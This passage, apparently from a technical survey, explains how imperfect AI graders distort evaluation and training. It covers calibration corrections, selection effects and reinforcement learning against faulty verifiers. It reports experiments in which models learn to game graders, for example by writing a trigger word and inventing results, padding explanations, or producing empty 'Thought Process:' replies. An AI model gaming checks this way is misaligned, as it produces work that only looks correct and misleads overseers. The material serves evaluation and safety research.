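The same applies to a reward model trained on such ratings. With ten times as many ratings, it will predict the raters' choices more accurately, including their preference for friendliness. OpenAI could not have learned from more thumbs-up data whether GPT-4o's agreeable answers were good advice. New ratings help where the old ones were sparse, for example on a topic that few users had asked about.

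Kohli estimates that ten people are worth about four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice what the nine models are worth. But the people's own majority defines the right answer in that comparison, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake that most people make. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that its results on biased model judges also apply to poorly instructed crowdworkers. If the majority often differs from the labels a team wants, the team has to correct for the difference.

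### Labels from a better source

The formula uses s and f, which can't be calculated from the score alone. To estimate them, a team needs a calibration set, a sample of work that both the grader and a more trustworthy source have marked. The source might be an expert who looks up the facts or an engineer who writes tests for the missing requirements, but it must detect what the grader misses. An engineer who checked the duration programs only on "1h30m", "45m" and "2h" would agree with the grader every time and conclude that f was zero.

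The team should normally draw the sample at random from the work it wants to score. In Crayton's study, the scorer agreed with the reference labels on 80% of a sample with many difficult cases and 92% of a balanced one. The difficult sample is better for finding faults, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary work.

The people who label the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the labels towards that verdict.

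Labels on the existing criteria won't reveal problems that no criterion covers, so someone also has to look at whole pieces of work without the rubric. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, did this for their company's food-ordering assistant. The assistant's judge scored conversations on understanding the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. People who read the full conversations found 30 recurring problems, and 15 of them fell outside the judge's categories, such as problems with keeping track of the customer's cart.

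The judge flagged many of these problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 test conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order, but the judge labeled 113 of them as tone of voice problems. The automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes ignored the judge's scores and passed all 220. Testing another thousand conversations would not have changed this, but reading a few dozen showed which categories were missing.

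### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once a team has estimated s and f, it can solve the score formula for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (score − f) / (s − f)

In the example this gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 40%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues applied it to model judges and added an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is:

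[score·(1 − score)/n + (1 − θ)²·f·(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·s·(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of items the judge scores, m₀ the number of wrong items in the calibration set and m₁ the number of right ones. With 10,000 scored items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the standard error is 3.5 points. With a million scored items it is still 3.4, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration labels. Doubling those labels to 400 lowers it to 2.5.

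Because the correction divides by (s − f)², a poor judge takes much more data to correct. If the judge passes right and wrong work equally often, s − f is zero and the correction is undefined. The ordering assistant's automatic check passed every conversation, whether or not it contained a defect, so no formula can recover the defect rate from its results.

Very small calibration sets can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge to decide whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the false-pass rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

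### How many labels it takes

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration labels narrow the interval to a width of around 10 points. The judge passes 90% of correct work and 30% of incorrect work, and the score is 30%, which corresponds to a true rate near zero. The lower half of the interval would be negative, so it is cut off. A true rate in the middle of the range would need more labels to get an interval this narrow.

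A team that pays for labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled work that is right. Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's score on all the work and adds the average difference between the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts on the calibration set. In the example this gives 50 + (40 − 50) = 40%. An improved version gives the judge's data less weight when the judge is less informative.

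The table shows how many labels each method needs to estimate the 40% to within 5 percentage points. These numbers apply when the labelled work is a random sample and the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | About 370 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | About 310 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | About 170 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction saves few labels here, and with a weaker judge it can need more labels than using no judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong work has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat trusted labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

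Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much labelling any unbiased method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true verdicts, using the judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). When the judge is right about the system's work no more often than the system is right about its tasks, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most halve that number, however many verdicts it produces.

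Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge might catch five of the ten wrong answers and reject five right ones. Half of its rejections would then be mistakes, and it would reduce the labelling by only about 20%.

The limit doesn't apply when checking work is much easier than doing it, or when a strong judge grades a weak system. The system in the table is right only 40% of the time, and the judge grades 86% of its answers correctly, so the saving can be slightly more than half. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests, the saving exceeded half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They note that better sampling methods may save somewhat more.

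When labels are very scarce, a little bias may be worth accepting for a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

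### One calibration shared by two systems

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the calibration set and the test contain different proportions of right and wrong work, as long as s and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't have this advantage. Even with the Rogan-Gladen correction, an evaluator can reuse a judge's calibration for a new system only if the judge's s and f are the same on that system's work.

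Researchers can rarely be sure that error rates measured on calibration data also hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. None of its 164 calibration pairs had two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs. It describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

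The assumption can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A is right 40% of the time and scores 50%, as before. System B is right 45% of the time, and 95% of its correct answers pass, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so only 5% of them pass. B then scores 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 45.5%. Applying A's calibration to both scores gives estimated accuracies of 40% for A and 34% for B, so A appears to lead by 6 points when B is actually ahead by 5.

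Sharing the calibration made the error worse. The raw scores already wrongly put A ahead by 4.5 points, and a shared correction divides that gap by s − f, which widens it but can't change the order.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and two judges graded their responses. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

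| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With the shared calibration, both 95% intervals were entirely below zero, so the result looked conclusive. Separate calibrations removed this false certainty, but the interval with Mistral Large as judge then ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which was too wide to be conclusive. Prediction-powered inference identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead.

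In the calibration data, s − f for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each system, and the difference between the systems, with intervals.

Similar values of s − f don't guarantee that a shared calibration will compare two models correctly. On mathematics questions, the true gap between the models was only 0.3 points, and the data didn't rule out equal values of s − f. The shared calibration still gave gaps of −8.9 and −5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero. Comparing systems this close requires separate labels for each one, or a weaker claim about which is better.

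Separate labels can also leave it unclear whether an effect is positive or negative. With 48 labels per prompt, Crayton's corrected estimate of one effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the 300 matched cases directly gave an estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

### When the correction goes out of date

A calibration can also fail for a single system if the system changes. Suppose a developer optimizes the 40% system against the grader, and the new version produces more of the kinds of wrong work that pass. The true rate is still 40%, but the false-pass rate rises from 20% to 60%. The score becomes:

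0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 74%

The developer applies the old correction and gets (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 72%. The raw score rose by 24 points and the corrected score by 32, even though the capability did not improve, so the correction made the false gain larger. Scoring another 10,000 items would reduce the uncertainty around the 72% but would not bring it closer to the true accuracy.

With the new false-pass rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 40%. But the grader now separates right from wrong work so poorly that the correction would need about 2,000 labels to come within 5 points. Using trusted labels alone would still take only about 370, so the developer would do better to stop using the grader for this estimate.

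Discovering that the old correction no longer holds takes far fewer labels. A random sample of about 85 fresh outputs would include roughly 50 wrong ones. The grader would pass about 10 of those at the old rate and about 30 at the new rate.

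## What happens when the best-scoring outputs or systems are selected

A score can also rise more than the capability does even if the model never changes. A developer can generate several answers and keep one that passes, or test several systems and keep the one with the highest score. Both raise the score, and how much of the increase reflects a real improvement depends on why the selected answer or system scored higher than the others.

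### Trying again until something passes

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of being right, in which case it passes, and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. The other 88% of attempts fail. The developer lets the model try again until an answer passes or the attempts run out:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 10% |
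| 5 | 47% | 8% | 39% |
| 20 | 92% | 15% | 77% |
| 100 | 100% | 17% | 83% |

Increasing the number of attempts from one to 20 raises the share of tasks with a right answer from 2% to 15%, while the pass rate rises from 12% to 92%. Only one in six passing answers is right, no matter how many attempts came before it, so more attempts can't raise the share of tasks with a right answer above one in six.

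With θ as the chance that an attempt is right, and s and f as the chances that right and wrong work pass, the ceiling is:

θ·s / (θ·s + (1 − θ)·f)

The ceiling doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so only a better model or a better grader can raise it. If new tests cut the wrong passes from 10% of attempts to 1%, 20 attempts would produce a passing answer for only 46% of tasks, half as many as before. But that answer would be right for 30% of all tasks, twice as many as before.

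A grader with no false passes has no such ceiling. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs comes close, so a developer can safely let a model try thousands of times. If the checker sometimes rejects a valid proof, the developer usually needs only more attempts.

### The ceiling in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, derived this ceiling and measured it on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They selected answers that passed each benchmark's original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus test sets to judge which of those were correct. For most models, they sampled 200 answers to each HumanEval task and 50 to each MBPP task.

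The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the more often its passing answers were wrong. Several weak models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many times they tried. Using the original tests both to choose the answers and to score them would have hidden this.

One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted them to whole numbers, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

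Some of the other errors are debatable because, as Stroebl and colleagues note, the tasks are often unclear about unusual inputs, such as an empty list. However, they excluded 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing answer from every model failed the larger test set, since the tests were probably at fault. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured rates don't carry over to current systems.

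In the invented example, the share of passing answers that are wrong stays constant because every task is equally hard. In a real benchmark, that share can grow with each attempt because the model soon solves the easy tasks and mostly hard ones remain. A passing answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model that has two kinds of task. Their values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval are:

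- 58% of tasks are easy, and an attempt at one is right 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and an attempt at one is right 13% of the time.
- The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

These values give the following results, as shares of all tasks:

| Attempt | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
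| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| All later attempts | 4.4% | 7.3% | 62% |

From the third attempt on, each new attempt adds more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the developer should therefore stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

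The measured results were similar. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With smaller penalties, the best number varied more, because the share of wrong answers rose steeply for some models and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain that difference.

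### Picking the best of ten equal systems

Selecting the top scorer can inflate its score even when the grader makes no errors. Suppose a developer tests ten systems on 100 items each, and every system has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error is 5 points, so some systems will score above 50% by chance. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 57.7% on average, 7.7 points above its true accuracy.

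Picking the winner does no harm here, because all ten systems are equally good. But the winner would score about 50% on average on 100 new items, so it would be a mistake to expect 57.7% from it.

If the systems really differ, picking the top scorer is useful, but its lead is still partly luck. If their true rates also have a spread of 5 points, the top scorer of ten will be about 10.9 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will be real.

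These figures assume that the systems' luck is independent. Systems that answer the same questions share some of that luck, for example when the test happens to contain many easy questions, so the inflation is usually smaller.

Testing on more items reduces the inflation from luck, but it also makes it more certain that the grader's bias determines which system scores highest. Suppose all ten systems are right 40% of the time. Nine of them average 50%, as in the earlier example where 20% of wrong work passes. The tenth system's mistakes are harder to spot, and 30% of them pass, so it averages 56%.

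| Items per system | Inflation of the winner's score if all ten systems are alike | Chance that the tenth system wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 points | 41% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | Almost 100% |

With 10,000 items, the developer will almost certainly choose the system whose mistakes are hardest to notice. That system will still lead when the same grader scores it on new items.

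### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The names of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe come from an earlier post by Garrabrant, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018). Two of these mechanisms matter most for selection.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. The lucky winner among the ten systems is another example. A developer who knows how noisy the test is can correct for this by expecting the winner to be less capable than its score suggests.

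Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was a good guide. For example, longer answers may be more complete among ordinary answers, but the longest of a thousand may ramble. This failure is harder to anticipate because ordinary answers don't show where the relationship stops holding.

The other two, causal and adversarial Goodhart, need someone to act on the measure, like the teacher who alters marks or the Texarkana contractors.

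Even purely random grading errors can do serious harm if a few are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores, which then come mostly from very large grading errors. A judge with an open-ended scale can make errors that large on a single item, but a pass-or-fail grader can't.

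### When the true score peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of selection going too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then used the proxies to select the best of the n answers.

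As n grew, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. A simple formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d·(α − β·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. d grows very slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.4 at 1,000 to only 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

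They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, since bell-curve noise alone would only have slowed the rise. To see how this can happen, suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that the 5% it scores highest are worthless, perhaps because they are long, confident answers to a different question. Every other answer's quality equals its percentile in the judge's ranking.

| Candidates | Average percentile of the chosen answer | Average quality | Chance that it is worthless |
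|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 5% |
| 4 | 80 | 62 | 19% |
| 10 | 91 | 52 | 40% |
| 50 | 98 | 7 | 92% |

The judge is very useful when choosing among four candidate answers, but when choosing among 50 it almost always picks a worthless one, even though its accuracy on ordinary answers is the same.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on 60,000 answers to one prompt. Their proxy agreed with the true reward except at the top of its range, where they reversed the relationship so that higher scores meant lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, picking at random with better odds for higher-scoring answers got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates.

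### Other shapes of the curve

The true score doesn't have to peak and fall. Khalaf and colleagues describe four cases, which depend on how true quality changes as the proxy score rises:

| As the proxy score rises, true quality | With more candidates, the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Keeps getting better |
| Rises, then falls near the top | Gets better, then worse |
| Falls, then rises near the top | Gets worse, then better |
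| Falls throughout | Gets worse from the start |

They argue that no other shape is possible, but this is true only if quality changes direction at most once. If quality rises, falls and rises again, the curve can do the same.

Constant errors and errors that depend only on the question belong in the first row, because they don't change the ranking of answers to the same question. A judge that scores every answer about tax law too high by the same amount will still pick the best answer to each tax question, but the average score will be inflated.

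Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) found two of these patterns in similar experiments, reported in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. The task was to find a short program that reproduces given inputs and outputs. A simple grader scored the candidates on surface features, such as which instructions they contained, without running them. When the set of possible programs was small, the chosen program's true score peaked near 512 candidates and had dropped to 0.10 by 2,048. With a grader that ran the programs, it reached 0.83. When the set was far larger, the true score under simple graders levelled off instead of falling.

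They also tested how well a grader's correlation with the truth predicts the benefit of selection. If the grader's scores and the true scores both follow bell curves, the expected gain is the correlation times the gain from a perfect grader. Their results didn't fit this rule. One grader with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect grader's gain when selecting from 4,096 candidates, while some language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 candidates. The gain from selection depends on how well the grader ranks the best-looking answers, and a correlation across all answers can hide that.

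In another test, a model asked to write answers that would fool a judge failed to raise the judge's scores. But selecting the best-scoring answers from ordinary attempts produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the result of running the code.

The peak also appears when true performance is measured by checking answers instead of by another model's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as standard best-of-n chose from more candidates. With a more pessimistic selection rule, accuracy kept improving.

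Better-trained reward models can support more selection, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates. As they increased the proxy's training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, √(ln M) grows only from 2.5 to 3.6. A formula using ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

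More data helped in this experiment because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, unlike ratings from people who share a bias.

A developer can choose the number of candidates by measuring where the true score peaks. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for this, but it requires true scores, or scores from a much better grader, for a sample of answers.

### Prompts and settings tuned on a benchmark

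Trying many prompts and keeping the best one also inflates the score. With 100 equally good prompts and 100 test items, the best prompt would score about 12.5 points above its true level if the prompts' chance errors were independent. The same applies to any setting a team adjusts while watching the score, such as the time limit or the number of retries. Testing the final choice on a second set of items, used only once, removes this inflation.

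Scoring on new tasks doesn't remove a gain that comes from the grader's bias. Suppose a team tunes a prompt on tasks like writing a function that parses durations, with tests that use only valid input. An instruction to accept input in any format may raise the score, because some careful programs had wrongly rejected valid durations such as "2h". The instruction also leads the model to drop the checks on bad input, and these tests can't detect that. New tasks with the same kind of tests will show the same gain.

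Asking a model for longer answers, as in the AlpacaEval experiment, can raise the score through causal Goodhart. Good answers are long because they contain more information, but asking for length doesn't necessarily add that information.

A mistake in a tuned prompt can spread further than a single bad choice among answers, because the system uses the prompt for every later request. Wahi mentions a case in which corrupted labels led a prompt optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. But a prompt is easier to inspect than a model's weights. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line and check whether each change would help a user or only raise the score. Wahi warns that a readable prompt can still have effects that are hard to foresee, so the team also has to look at the new answers.

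## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

Training on a grader's verdicts changes the model's weights, so a reviewer can only find out what the model learned by examining its later work. Most papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Verifiable" means that software can compute the reward automatically, but the reward can still be wrong.

### One training step

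In the most common version, the model attempts each task several times and the trainer compares the attempts with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a single step:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one task.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
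4. The trainer adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight functions to read durations. Two are correct, two handle valid durations but not malformed input, and four can't read even valid durations. The table compares the original three tests with a stronger set that also checks malformed input.

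| Program | How many | Advantage with the three tests | Advantage with the stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Careless | 2 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Broken | 4 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With the three tests, training encourages the careless programs exactly as much as the right ones. If the group had contained two careless programs, six broken ones and no right ones, each careless program would have had an advantage of +1.73, and training would have encouraged only wrong code. If all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task, however many were careless.

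### Why a recurring false pass keeps paying

The careless program passes every time the task comes up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes this kind of grader error as a standing reward for one particular wrong program. That study is separate from the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

Suppose that at first 40% of the model's programs are right, 12% are careless and 48% are broken. Suppose also that training makes broken programs rarer but doesn't change the ratio of right to careless ones.

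| Stage of training | Right | Careless | Broken | Score | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 12% | 48% | 52% | 20% |
| Middle | 53% | 16% | 32% | 68% | 33% |
| Late | 70% | 21% | 8% | 92% | 71% |
| End | 77% | 23% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The share of the model's programs that are correct rises from 40% to 77%. It stops there because every program now passes, so the grader's scores provide no signal for further training. The formula for repeated attempts gives the same ceiling. The false-pass rate rises from 20% to 100%, although nobody changed the tests, because the careless programs make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

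In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of right answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If that also holds for wrong answers that always pass, careless programs would eventually replace right ones on any task where the careless ones were more common at the start.

### Random error mostly slows learning

If the grader's mistakes are random, no kind of wrong program passes more reliably than another, so the model has nothing to move towards. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by

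(s − f) / σ

where s and f are again the chances that right and wrong work pass, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If s is larger than f, training makes wrong answers rarer. If the two are equal, training has no direction, and if f is larger, the model gets worse.

The earlier grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model is right 40% of the time, half of its answers pass, so σ is 0.5 and the difference in advantage is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. A perfect grader would give 2.04, so the imperfect grader pushes the model in the right direction at about three quarters of the speed.

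Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks while flipping rewards at random. Accuracy rose when s − f was positive and fell when it was negative, as the analysis predicts. The analysis also predicts that any positive value eventually leads to the same accuracy, but real training stops before reaching that point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the scores from this experiment when s − f was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

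Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how many random grading errors training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Each group of answers had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed.

| Groups with reversed results | Loss in the final score |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | Less than 1 point |
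| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | Much larger |

The losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20%, the average is still 60% of the correct advantage and has the same sign, which is why this kind of error does little damage.

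Errors that affected only some of the answers in a group did more harm. Without errors, the best score during training was 90.0%. It was 86.4% when Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the individual programs' results, and 85.4% when they reversed 10% of the individual test results. They also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. In a single run each, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge made more mistakes, and its mistakes may also have been less random.

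Some models can be far less tolerant of reward errors than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Some of the apparent tolerance may have little to do with the grader. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model may have already seen the questions, since it could complete more than half of them word for word from their first 60%. A rise in accuracy on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything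 from the grader.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random grading errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger. The researchers used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can always find the right answer. They then planted one error at a time in the grader. Each model trained for 500 steps, giving four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. The table shows the share of answers that were actually correct on 500 further questions.

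| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
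| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors delayed learning, though when the grader failed half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training. The formula marker also caused only a delay, because the model could stop using it and then learn normally. Near misses and "Certainly" led to a plateau, where the model improved at first but stopped improving too early, and "python" led to collapse.

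The two trigger words earned the same reward but led to different behavior. The model that learned "Certainly" started its answers with the word and then usually did the calculation properly. Once every answer passed, training no longer rewarded accuracy. The model could still do the task, since Qwen found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after training with a correct grader.

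The model that learned "python" wrote some code and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534 instead of the correct 79.637. The grader passed each of these answers, so training replaced working arithmetic with invented results.

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-token phrases. Before training, they measured how often each phrase appeared and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct grader would give to answers containing the phrase. A positive value means that those answers are better than the rest of their group. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

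| Phrase that always passes | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true score | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase in correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in correct sums |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Dropped the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the instructions without answering |

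The phrases "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally strong signs of a bad answer. The rarer one disappeared before it did any harm, but the more common one became dominant. Phrases associated with good answers spread even when they were rare, and training then levelled off.

A low error rate at the start doesn't make a grader safe. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepts near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the right number. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

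A very high error rate can also be harmless. Another grader marked every correct answer written in English as wrong, so at first it rejected almost all correct work. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

Whether a trigger causes harm also depends on the model and on how reliably the trigger works. A version of Qwen that already followed instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it. When the grader accepted "python" only half the time, the original models didn't exploit it either. When it accepted "python" 80% of the time, they exploited it but recovered part of their accuracy.

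These errors are artificial, and few real graders pass every answer that contains a certain word, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with ordinary model judges. One judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase introducing reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:" with no answer. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

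### Training with the true score in view

Outside arithmetic, researchers seldom know the true score of every answer. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute it. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten facts, such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. The model has to explain the decision by naming the facts that led to it. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out exactly which facts matter in each case.

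The true score combines precision, the share of the named facts that matter, with recall, the share of the relevant facts that the model names:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Small penalties apply for a wrong decision or an overlong answer. An explanation that names eight facts when only three matter has full recall but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against either the exact score or one of several faulty graders. The model scored 0.731 before training. The table gives its true score after training, measured on 96 cases from rules it had not seen. It shows two scores where they ran the training twice.

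| What the grader rewards | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Naming enough facts to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.714 |
| The exact score, with each fact misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The exact score, with a model judge reading the explanation | 0.865 |

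The grader that checks only whether the named facts settle the decision can't detect padding, because extra facts never make an explanation less sufficient. In the run that ended with a true score of 0.667, this grader's score was 0.940. The model had learned to name more facts, an average of 7.5 instead of 6.0. Its explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

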